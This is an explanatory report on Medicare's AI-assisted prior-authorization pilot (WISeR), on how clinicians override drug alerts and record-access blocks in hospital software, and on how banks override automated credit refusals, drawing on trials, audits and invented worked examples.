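If the clinic gives up, the insurer can keep its payment even if the denial was wrong. Safeguards based on resubmissions and appeals work only when somebody contests the denial. To catch wrongful denials that nobody contests, Medicare has to rely on clinicians' review of each denial and on its own audits.

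The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained a CMS reporting guide showing that a low quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5–10%. A cut of that size could still deter a few wrongful refusals. Suppose a company makes 900 correct refusals and earns the same amount for each. If careless reviewing brought the full 10% cut, the company would need 100 more refusals, all wrong and never reversed, to make up the loss. Each wrongful refusal after those would add to its income. CMS can also withhold all payments or remove a company from the pilot, but whether these stronger penalties deter wrongful refusals depends on whether its auditors find the errors.

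These figures describe what a company stands to gain. They don't establish that any company refused a patient for money.

### What went wrong in the first months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain records about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages in September, with more in October. The records show that the launch was rushed. About a month beforehand, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

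Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in the October records in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. On 6 February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. On 27 February, CMS wrote to Zyter, the Arizona contractor, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to clinics or patients. In March, CMS told Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, that clinics had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and questioned the company's pattern of denials.

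These failures would stop people at the first two stages of a review. A clinic in Arizona that received no letter might not know it had anything to contest. A clinic in Washington that received a blank letter knew it had a problem but couldn't tell what to correct, even though CMS requires refusal letters to explain the decision in detail.

Two of the companies mostly blamed the hurried launch in their written replies. Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, took responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected its clinical reviews, and that it was meeting the deadlines by the end of February. The records Hanson examined contain no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer.

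EFF also found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These counts don't measure how many refusals were wrong. Clinics new to the system probably sent many incomplete requests, and each failed resubmission counts as another refusal for the same patient.

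The records contain even less information about the AI. EFF says the public still knows little about how the companies' systems work. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that when CMS took corrective action against Virtix, the agency's findings concerned missed deadlines, not the accuracy of Virtix's AI. So far, the best-documented problems are missing letters, unfinished websites and slow answers, which would have harmed patients even if the software had judged every case correctly.

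### When the clock stops too early

WISeR's three-day target doesn't cover the whole wait. Every request needs a tracking number from a separate Medicare contractor, and CMS warns that creating one can take 24 to 36 hours because the system processes requests in batches. If the company refuses a request before the number arrives, the clinic can't resubmit until it does, so even a refusal within minutes can leave the patient waiting until the next day for the review to start.

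The wait can be much longer. One clinician in Ohio complained of waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number while patients had their surgery cancelled. In such a case, a company could still report a decision within three days if it counted only the time up to its decision. The House Democrats asked CMS for the part of the wait that this count leaves out, as well as the time from first request to final payment.

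Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington State, waited more than seven weeks for approval of a steroid injection for severe back pain, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell. The company reviewing his request refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March. He couldn't drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. He tried to pay for the injection himself but was refused.

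The report comes from a Democratic senator who opposes WISeR, and Edgerly is one patient. But his case shows that a later reversal is a poor measure of success, because he would be listed in a table of results as having received his treatment.

### The people who give up

The same report includes data from hospitals, which see the delays directly but also have a financial interest in the treatments. The University of Washington's medical system said in April 2026 that answers took 15–20 days on average and that almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. The report compares that response time with one to three days before WISeR, but it is unclear what the earlier figure measured, since traditional Medicare had rarely required such approvals.

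A Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals found that hospitals had added staff and working hours to deal with prior authorization. They also reported that Virtix let only the employee who submitted a request see updates on it, so when that person was out of the office, nobody else could check whether the company had answered or what it had requested. A large hospital can assign more people to this work, but a rural practice with one administrator may have to choose which denials to challenge.

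Patients do some of the work too. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. In February, he learned on arrival that he needed approval. He had to make a second trip to get the injection, which brought his total driving time to ten hours. His clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, but he didn't go.

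Curry got his injection, but someone with a worse back or no car might have given up sooner. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argues that the burden is heaviest for older people, who tend to be sicker and have less money to pay for their own care. Some of the material that patients have to understand is written at a first-year university level, and older people are less likely to know enough about health insurance to appeal. Patients whose doctors are too busy to help have to manage most of the appeal alone.

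### What the JAMA study found

The best evidence on how much care patients went without comes from a research letter that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published in *JAMA* on 26 October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 310 million patient records, to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the treatments covered by WISeR.

A simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 would have mixed up the effect of WISeR with anything else that changed. Neprash and Barnett therefore compared two changes, a method called difference-in-differences:

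effect = (change in the six pilot states) − (change everywhere else)

The researchers compared the two years before the launch with January to June 2026. For example, if injections rose by 20 a month in an average state outside the pilot but fell by 90 a month in an average pilot state, the estimated effect would be −110 injections a month.

Visits for spinal steroid injections fell by an estimated 109.6 a month, or 15.0%, according to HealthDay (2026). Visits for the other targeted treatments fell by 56.3 a month, or 19.5%. If these are averages for each pilot state, as the state-by-state monthly data suggest, the total drop in recorded injection visits was about 3,900 over six months.

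The method assumes that the pilot states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* checks this by looking at treatments that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but left out. Their use did not change significantly. If a wider problem in those six states had reduced care, use of these treatments would probably have fallen too, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the new requirement caused the decline.

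The study counts treatments but doesn't examine whether each patient who went without one met Medicare's rules. Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

The figures also don't distinguish patients whom an insurer refused from patients whose clinics never asked for approval. A doctor who finds the forms too much trouble may stop offering the injection. Patients who are never offered it have no denial to appeal, so even a perfect appeals process would not help them.

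The fall in spinal injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months of 2026 to 9% in the next three, while the fall in the other treatments shrank from 21% to 18%. The researchers suggest that the companies fixed early problems, that doctors learned what to submit, or both. Some of the early fall may also have been delayed treatment, since a request made in January that took 83 days would lead to an injection in spring.

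If injections recovered because doctors learned to fill in the forms, many of those lost early on probably weren't wasteful, since the patients' backs hadn't changed between March and April. But the clinics may also have learned to choose patients more carefully, which is what CMS wants. Barnett, a physician, asks whether the extra work is worthwhile if it ends up making little difference to who gets care. Answering that would require reviewing the missing patients' records and data on what happened to them afterwards, such as whether they turned to opioids.

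### Medicare's defence

CMS defends the WISeR pilot first by pointing out that it doesn't change what Medicare covers. The companies have to apply existing coverage rules, using records that clinics already had to keep. CMS chose treatments that are usually elective, and it excludes emergency care. An unnecessary operation or implant can hurt a patient as well as waste money, and checking beforehand can spare a clinic from repaying Medicare years later.

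It also says that AI never makes the final decision not to pay. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, CMS audits the companies, and patients and clinics can still appeal denied claims. The letters show some of this oversight, since CMS found the backlogs within weeks and demanded that the companies fix them. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* quotes Abe Sutton, who runs CMS's pilots, as saying that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. CMS plans to exempt clinics with good records, which would spare many honest clinics the process.

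The argument about existing coverage rules responds well to people who think Medicare should pay for whatever a doctor orders. It responds less well to Edgerly, whose problem was that the company took seven weeks to agree that he qualified. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics also doubt the clinician's review can overcome automation bias, especially when reviewers have heavy workloads.

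CMS could settle part of the dispute by publishing its audits. If auditors randomly sampled uncontested denials and found nearly all of them correct, the payment system would look much less dangerous. The House Democrats have asked when CMS will release the audits.

Congress has been divided over the pilot. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should first have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress for review. In June, a House committee voted to cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that kept WISeR running was due to expire on 11 December.

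The time limits will matter more if CMS extends WISeR to other kinds of care. A planning document from June 2025 lists possible additions, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, but Sutton said in June 2026 that CMS was not considering any changes to the list. A patient with long-term back pain can survive a three-day wait for an answer, though it may be miserable. Even the two-day limit for urgent requests would be too long for an air ambulance, so the crew would have to fly before payment was settled.

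## How clinicians override automated blocks inside the hospital

A surgeon who disagrees with an insurer's decision has to persuade someone else to change it, but inside the hospital she can often override the software herself, sometimes with one click. The hospital has to decide how much effort an override should take, because clinicians stop reading warnings that are too easy to override, and patients wait for drugs they need when overriding is too hard.

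### The blocks a clinician meets

Hospital doctors usually order drugs through a computer, which checks each order for allergies, wrong doses and dangerous combinations, and displays an alert if it finds a problem. A soft stop is an alert that the clinician can dismiss, and a hard stop blocks the order. Usage varies. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) also counts an alert as a hard stop if a third party can lift it. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, uses "nearly hard stop" for a block that the clinician can lift only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

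Nurses take many drugs from locked dispensing cabinets on the ward. A hospital can set a cabinet to release only drugs that a pharmacist has checked for the patient. An override lets the nurse take a drug before the check, which she may have to do if a patient stops breathing after an opioid overdose. But then no pharmacist has looked at the order, and the nurse can also select drugs that nobody ordered for the patient, which makes it easier to pick the wrong one. Hospitals can limit that risk by allowing overrides only for a short list of urgent drugs.

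Record systems can hide some files, such as psychiatric notes, from staff who aren't treating the patient. Emergency access, often called "breaking the glass", lets a clinician open a hidden file at once by giving a reason, and the hospital reviews the access afterwards.

A risk score doesn't block a prescription by itself, but colleagues may treat it as binding. Suppose a pharmacist refuses to dispense an opioid because the patient has a high NarxCare score. The doctor can't override the refusal in the software, because the pharmacist made the decision. She needs the pharmacist to accept her assessment, including facts the score may not reflect, such as a cancer diagnosis. The hospital can help by stating in writing that the score is only advice and by naming a senior clinician who can settle such disagreements at any hour.

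### Four override designs

| Design | What the clinician does | Time needed | What the hospital has on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissible alert | Clicks to continue | Seconds | At most, that she dismissed it |
| Alert requiring a reason | Picks or types a reason | Usually under a minute | A reason, which may be just "other" |
| Alert requiring a second person | Phones a pharmacist or laboratory | Minutes, or far longer if nobody answers | Ideally both names and the reason |
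| Full hard stop | Changes the treatment or gets the software changed | Possibly days | The refused order, but not whether the patient needed it |

A hospital can use several of these at once. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for Boston clinics that sorted drug interactions by severity. If a combination was life-threatening, the prescriber had to stop one drug before ordering the other. If it was likely to cause serious injury, she could cancel the order or give a reason for continuing. For less serious interactions, the system displayed a warning without interrupting her.

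### The warfarin trial

The best-known test of a nearly hard stop involved warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania published the results in 2010, and Strom and Schinnar summarise them in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011).

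The team randomly split 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals into two groups. In the first group, the computer refused any order for one of the drugs if the patient was already on the other. The message called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned to warn the clinician about bleeding, as was already the practice.

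After 57% of the 194 alerts in the first group, clinicians did not order the drug again within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of 148 equivalent cases in the control group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board had hesitated to approve the trial because it was sure the block would work and thought it might be wrong to deny it to the control group. About six months into the planned seven, the board stopped the trial because the block had delayed or stopped needed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited one day and three days for warfarin. The researchers found no infection or clot in these patients' records that the delays could have caused. However, the four made up about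 one in 13 of the 52 patients whose orders the block had affected.

The ten-minute measure also hid this kind of failure, because it counted a doctor giving up on an order as a success whether the order was dangerous or the patient needed it.

Strom thought clinicians had probably been distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* The alert's wording may have contributed. It told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic, and mentioned the call to the pharmacy only for people ordering the antibiotic. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

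It is unclear whether the block did more harm than good. David Bates, a Boston physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, argued that going without the antibiotic was riskier for those patients than the drug interaction, because it is the best drug for some serious infections. Strom and Schinnar leave the question open, because answering it would require checking how many patients who received both drugs were harmed. The hospitals continued the pharmacists' calls, and Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

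Later research on alerts is more favorable overall. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that followed patients reported benefits. The exceptions include the delays in the Pennsylvania trial and a rise in surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic use in heart surgery. Another review, *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, concludes that such software reduces medication errors, but that its net benefit is hard to estimate because researchers generally report benefits and harms in different studies. The Pennsylvania trial is still valuable because its researchers looked for both.

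Blocks can also lead to unwanted orders. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It appeared when a primary care doctor opened the patient's file, with a drug order already ticked, and the doctor had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%. The alert helped lower patients' blood pressure, but in four cases a patient told the doctor about a drug that the doctor had apparently ordered by mistake. A doctor who wants to start the appointment may accept the order just to dismiss the alert.

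### When overriding becomes a habit

Clinicians usually override alerts that are easy to dismiss. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. A high override rate can be reasonable, because many alerts are trivial or wrong. Reviewers who checked the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. These figures are hard to compare because each study set its own criteria.

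The Boston system should have had fewer overrides than most, because its managers had already removed many false alarms. Prescribers still overrode 60% of its 24,849 interruptive alerts over three years. Slight and colleagues examined 496 of these overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Because of this sampling, the figure doesn't describe prescribers in general. Some of the 158 inappropriate overrides allowed drug combinations that can damage the heart or make blood pressure fall sharply.

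In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had chosen the reason "will monitor as recommended", but only 43 (35.5%) did the monitoring, so most of these recorded reasons were untrue. To make the reason useful, somebody has to check a few weeks later whether the patient had the test.

Evidence from an emergency department in Seoul suggests that doctors override alerts less often when cases are more urgent. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that doctors there overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts, with rates of 57% for the sickest patients and 69% for the least ill. Trainee doctors overrode more often than senior ones. Perhaps doctors read warnings more carefully when a patient is in danger, or perhaps alerts for minor injuries matter less.

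Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan made overriding much harder. A doctor who wanted to prescribe a contraindicated drug combination had to phone a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, and then enter a reason. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) reports 170 distinct cases in a year. Doctors overrode the alert in 111 of them, or 65.3%. Each override took a phone call, so these can't have been reflexes. Nearly a third involved two types of cholesterol drug, statins and fibrates.

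The researchers found no harm from the combinations in the patients' records, but 111 cases are too few to rule out a rare danger. By a standard rule of thumb, if no harm occurs in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 2.7% here. The hospital also learned little from the calls, because doctors nearly always gave their reason as "others" and the system recorded that a pharmacist had issued a password but not what they and the doctor had discussed.

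### Why a phone call stopped duplicate tests

The Cleveland Clinic in Ohio also requires doctors to phone someone to override a block. Since 2011 it has blocked same-day repeat orders for certain laboratory tests. A doctor who still wants the test has to call the laboratory's client services desk, which records the doctor's name, department and reason. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors overrode only 3% of these blocks. The clinic's own reports give a success rate of 92–93%, which suggests the true figure may be nearer 7%. Both figures are far below Hokkaido's 65.3%.

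The difference probably comes from what the clinic chose to block. Procop (2014), in *Strategies for Appropriate Test Utilization*, explains that a committee started with a dozen tests that it thought no patient needs twice in a day. It showed the list to the whole medical staff and, as it added tests, left out any that were disputed. The clinic's leaders insisted on a way to order a repeat, and a technician could quickly take a test off the list if it caused trouble. The clinic found no safety problems in the first year. In Hokkaido, the drug labels warned against each combination, but doctors evidently thought many were worth prescribing.

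Cleveland's doctors didn't read the alerts any more carefully. According to Physician's Weekly, many tried to click past the block several times before realising they couldn't, although the message told them to call. The design worked because clicking couldn't bypass the block and patients rarely lost anything if the doctor gave up on the order. In the warfarin trial, the block failed when doctors gave up on a drug that patients needed urgently.

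The clinic's regional hospitals used a dismissible alert instead. Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing duplicate testing*, report that the alert stopped 42.6% of duplicates and saved $3.52 per alert, compared with 92.3% and $16.08 for the hard stop. The hospitals had different mixes of staff, so the type of alert may not explain the whole gap. Horng and colleagues point out that the clinic's savings figures leave out the time doctors spent on the phone.

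Horng and colleagues tried a method that needs no override. In a Boston emergency department, the ordering screen put a red highlight around the checkbox of anything a colleague had already ordered during that visit. Unintentional duplicate orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans, with no clear change for drugs. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. A highlight is useful when clinicians make mistakes because they lack a fact, but it won't stop someone who knows the fact and goes ahead anyway.

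### Choosing a design

The right design depends on how often the block is right, how much harm a delay does, and how much harm a mistaken override does. Let *p* be the share of blocks that are right, *m* the share of those that clinicians override anyway, and *H* the average harm from each of those overrides. Let *D* be the average harm from the block to a patient who did need the order. The expected harm per block is then

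*pmH* + (1 − *p*)*D*

A stricter design lowers *m* but raises *D*.

In this invented example, a hospital's software blocks a drug combination 1,000 times a year. The combination seriously injures 2% of the patients who receive it by mistake. The last three columns give total serious injuries a year, depending on how often the block is right.

| Design | Correct blocks overridden (*m*) | Needed orders where delay causes serious injury (*D*) | Block right 50% of the time | Right 90% | Right 99.9% |
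| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissible alert | 60% | 0% | 6 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Reason required | 40% | 0% | 4 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Second person required | 10% | 2% | 11 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Full hard stop | 0% | 25% | 125 | 25 | 0.25 |

If the block is right 90% of the time, requiring a phone call to a second person is safest. Mistaken overrides then injure 1.8 patients (900 × 10% × 2%) and delays injure two (100 × 2%). If the block is right only half the time, delays under that design injure ten patients, and asking only for a reason is safer. On these numbers, the phone call becomes the better choice when the block is right more than about 77% of the time, and the full hard stop becomes better above about 99.1%.

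Strom similarly said that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive, for example to block a pregnant woman's prescription for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. Even then, the hospital needs a fast way to correct the record, because it may wrongly list the patient as pregnant.

Reducing *D* is often better than choosing a different design. In the warfarin trial, the patient's treatment depended on a busy doctor remembering to make a call. The software could instead send the held order to a pharmacist, who would phone the doctor. If the order was still unresolved after 15 minutes, a senior clinician could release the drug. If this cut the injuries from delay in the example from 2% to 0.5%, requiring a second person would be better than asking for a reason whenever the block was right more than about 45% of the time.

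The formula treats each alert separately, but every extra alert makes clinicians less likely to read the others, which raises *m* for all of them. Hospitals therefore need to remove alerts as well as add them. Nasuhara and colleagues, whose hospital's 170 cases had produced 1,449 alerts, suggest that once a doctor overrides an alert, it should be temporarily switched off for that patient and those drugs.

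Powers and colleagues, who reviewed the research on hard stops, want hospitals to check for possible harm and involve users throughout the design, according to TechTarget. A hospital could run a new block silently for a month, recording the orders it would have stopped. Pharmacists could then review those orders and estimate *p* before any patient had to wait.

### Emergency access with review afterwards

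For restricted records, *D* can be very large. An unconscious patient may have a drug allergy that is mentioned only in a hidden psychiatric file, and the doctor can't wait until morning for a privacy officer. The main danger of allowing access is that an employee will read a neighbour's file out of curiosity. The hospital can't undo that harm, but the prospect of being caught can deter most people, so it makes sense to open the file first and review the access later.

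To open a blocked file, the clinician confirms who she is and selects or types a reason. The file opens immediately and stays open for a limited time, and the system notifies the reviewer. This works only if the hospital has given emergency access in advance to everyone who might need it, including a temporary doctor on her first night shift.

The review should not treat every use of emergency access as suspicious. Suppose staff use it 1,000 times a month and 20 of those uses are improper. A reviewer who questioned every use would bother staff about 980 proper ones. She could first set aside the uses by clinicians who also wrote a note or an order for the patient that day. If that left 100 uses, she could ask the staff involved what happened, and check a small random sample of the other 900 in case someone treating the patient looked at more than they needed.

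A pharmacist can review dispensing-cabinet overrides in a similar way, by checking the next morning that each drug matches an order. But a wrong drug can kill a patient in minutes, too soon for that review to help. For the most dangerous drugs, such as those that paralyse the breathing muscles, a second nurse should check the label at the cabinet. An antidote that a patient needs within seconds should stay on the list of drugs that one nurse can take alone.

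### How fear of blame closes an open route

A clinician may be allowed to override a block but be afraid to. If she overrides an alert and the patient bleeds, the hospital has a record of the warning, her name and the time she ignored it. If the patient instead gets worse while waiting because she accepted the block, the record contains only a refused order, and nobody may appear to have made a decision. The Pennsylvania researchers found the four delays because they looked for them every month. A hospital that reviews only overrides would have missed them, and its staff would have the same reason as the employment office staff in Poland to leave errors alone.

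An alert's wording can add to the kind of fear that held back the doctors in the pain-relief case. A junior doctor who reads that a combination is "completely prohibited" may expect trouble if she prescribes it, even when the next line allows an exception. The hospital could instead write, "These drugs together can cause serious bleeding. If your patient needs both, call the pharmacist on 4410, who can release either drug now."

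Fear may also make the records less useful. Nasuhara and colleagues suspect negligence when doctors choose "others" as their reason, but doctors may also choose it because a vague answer is the hardest to hold against them later. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without interviewing the doctors.

To reduce this fear, a hospital can review samples of both overridden blocks and blocks that nobody overrode, and check whether each patient got the right treatment in time. It can promise not to discipline anyone for an honest override that turns out badly. It can also let a junior doctor phone a senior one, who takes over the decision and is named in the record.

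## How banks override an automated credit refusal

A loan officer who approves an applicant the software refused takes a risk much like that of a doctor who overrides an alert. If the borrower defaults, the bank has a record of the low score and the officer's signature. The bank never learns that it turned away a good customer when an officer lets a mistaken refusal stand, because the applicant borrows elsewhere or goes without. But a bank can estimate the cost of both mistakes more easily than a hospital can, and it can check later whether the applicants its officers approved repaid their loans.

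### What a loan officer can set aside

An automated credit decision usually combines a score cutoff, policy rules and data checks. The score estimates how likely an applicant is to default (stop repaying), and the software refuses anyone who scores below the cutoff. Policy rules exclude applicants for particular facts, such as debt payments above 40% of income, whatever their score. Data checks test whether the applicant is a real person who has given true information.

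Officers' powers vary between banks, but a typical arrangement might look like this:

| Part of the decision | Example of a refusal | What an officer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score cutoff | The score is 625 and the cutoff is 640 | Approve anyway, with a reason and perhaps a second signature |
| The bank's own policy rule | The applicant started her job only last year | Ask a senior officer for an exception |
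| A rule that comes from law | The applicant is too young to sign a contract | Nothing |
| Data check | The stated income doesn't match payroll records | Get better evidence and repeat the check |

Approving an applicant whose score is below the cutoff is called a low-side override. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, uses "high-side override" for refusing an applicant whom the system would accept.

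Some refusals can be reversed without an override. The borrower with the paid-off car loan met her lender's 40% rule once the lender had the right figures, so an officer who corrects them and reruns her application makes no exception for her. An applicant with an accurate score of 625 does need an exception, because she did not meet the bank's rules and wants the officer to decide that the score misses something about her.

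A bank should count overrides that correct data errors separately from other overrides. If it counts them together, errors in its data will make its officers look too generous, and a limit on overrides will also stop people from getting those errors fixed.

### From the request to the tracking report

In this invented case, a self-employed electrician asks for $15,000 to buy a van. Her score is 625, mostly because she has only had one credit card. After reading the refusal notice, she asks the bank to reconsider and sends two years of tax returns, a year of bank statements and her landlord's record of 36 on-time rent payments.

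An underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications, now reviews the file by hand (manual underwriting). She checks that the documents are genuine, works out the electrician's average income after business costs, and subtracts rent, debts and living expenses. She tests whether the remainder would cover the loan payment in a bad month. She also asks about things the electrician had no reason to send, such as an unpaid tax bill.

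If a request for $15,000 is too much, the underwriter can counteroffer with, for example, $9,000. According to an article on credit scoring in *Perspectives*, overrides and counteroffers can both help widen access to credit.

Banks often limit how much one person can approve. This bank might let an underwriter override a refusal alone for loans up to $10,000, require a manager's signature up to $50,000, and send anything larger to a committee. These limits reduce the damage from one person's bad judgment. But the van loan needs a manager's signature, and the seller may not hold the van if the manager is on holiday for three weeks, so someone else needs the same authority while she is away.

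The underwriter then records a reason code. *Model Management Best Practices*, by the credit-scoring company FICO, recommends a code for every override and warns against vague ones such as "general" or "miscellaneous". These are as uninformative as the "others" that doctors in Hokkaido nearly always chose. Specific codes, such as "short credit history, income proven by tax returns", let the bank later compare how loans approved for different reasons perform. If loans coded "long-standing customer" default twice as often as loans with other codes, the bank should probably stop treating that reason as sufficient.

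Finally, the bank tracks the loan. The FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, tells banks to review reports on how their overrides perform and to act when a scoring model gets worse.

### The break-even default rate

Suppose a loan earns the bank $600 if the borrower repays and loses $4,000 if she defaults. If *d* is the share of borrowers who default, the average profit per loan is

600(1 − *d*) − 4,000*d* = 600 − 4,600*d*

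This is zero when *d* = 600/4,600, or about 13%. The bank needs nearly seven good loans to pay for each bad one.

On these figures, the bank should set its cutoff at the score where about 13% of applicants default. If 20% of people with the electrician's score default, lending to all of them would lose an average of $320 each. Lending to her still makes sense if her documents bring her estimated chance of default below 13%. The underwriter can accept that the score is accurate for most people who have it and still conclude that this applicant is less likely to default than they are.

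Reviews also cost money. If the bank spends $12,000 on staff time to review requests and approves 120 of them, each approved loan has to earn back $100, which lowers the break-even rate to 500/4,600, or 10.9%. The calculation leaves out the applicant's gains and losses. The electrician might earn far more than $600 with the van, but a default would hurt her as well as the bank.

If a bank approves 120 of the 3,000 applicants who scored below its cutoff, its low-side override rate is 4%. If it divided the 120 approvals by all of its applicants, say 12,000, it would report 1%, so two banks' rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

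### Checking whether the overrides were sound

Two years later, the bank compares the 120 loans with loans to people who scored just above the cutoff. These results are invented too.

| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Average profit per loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides, actual result | 120 | 12 | 10% | $140 |
| Overrides, as their scores predicted | 120 | 24 | 20% | −$320 |
| Applicants just above the cutoff | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | $48 |

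The bank could approve more people without reviewers by lowering its cutoff slightly, and those people would resemble the ones just above the current cutoff. Here the officers did a little better than a lower cutoff would have. They also approved people whose scores predicted 24 defaults, but only 12 occurred.

With 120 loans, some of this could be luck. If the true default rate were the predicted 20%, the bank would see 12 or fewer defaults less than 1% of the time, so it has strong evidence that its officers know something the score doesn't reflect. But if the true rate were 13%, it would see 12 or fewer about one time in five, so it can't be confident that its overrides make money.

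The comparison is fair only if the loans are about the same age and size. Loans approved by override last month haven't had time to default, and officers may have reduced the amounts they lent.

A low default rate can also mean that officers are too cautious. If only three of the 120 borrowers defaulted, the officers probably turned down many others who would have repaid. The bank has no repayment data on the remaining 2,880 applicants unless it lends to some of them. It could lend to a random 50 of the people below the cutoff whom its officers turned down. At a 20% default rate, this would cost about $16,000 and leave about ten people with debts they couldn't repay, so the loans should be small. FICO suggests a similar test for high-side overrides, in which a lender approves a small portion of the people it would otherwise decline and tracks their repayment.

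### Do loan officers improve on the software?

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the effect of extra discretion on 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicted late payment and recommended a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit to reflect what they knew. The rest continued to see a single recommended limit, and none of the companies knew about the experiment.

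After that, the gap between actual lending and the recommendation grew 18% more among companies with the slider than among the others. The companies with the slider moved credit between customers, making a few large increases and many small cuts, without lending more in total. Their customers' later payment records and credit scores also improved more than those of the other companies' customers.

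The improvement in credit risk came only from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other firms, lenders did just as well without the slider. When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but won more orders, which may have been their aim.

The final paper, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), likewise reports larger falls in credit risk and larger rises in sales orders. But the 2019 draft followed lending for only three months after the slider appeared, and changing a business customer's limit differs from reversing a decision to refuse a consumer credit. Credit2B did not save the slider settings, so the researchers inferred the slider's use from the amounts lent. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, people plausibly add most where the software has the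 least information, as with the electrician who has one credit card.

In a larger experiment on car loans, software outperformed human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) covers 140,000 applications that a big lender randomly assigned to one or the other. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. They also carried higher interest rates, which probably explains some of the extra profit.

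According to the later journal version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. This is a problem for low-side overrides, because every applicant below the cutoff is risky by the bank's own measure. The gap was also wider at thresholds where the underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of the paper, describes these as the thresholds where "strategic manipulation" is most rewarding. For example, an underwriter who earns a bonus for each approval has a reason to push a weak application past the threshold.

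However, an override is closer to the arrangement Costello and colleagues studied, in which people could adjust the software's output, than to the car-loan experiment, which compared people with software. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also examines people working with software, using records from a small-business lender whose loan officers decided after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit neatly into a database, such as an owner's explanation of a bad quarter. They added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

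The instructions loan officers receive may also affect their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu and his co-authors in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations.

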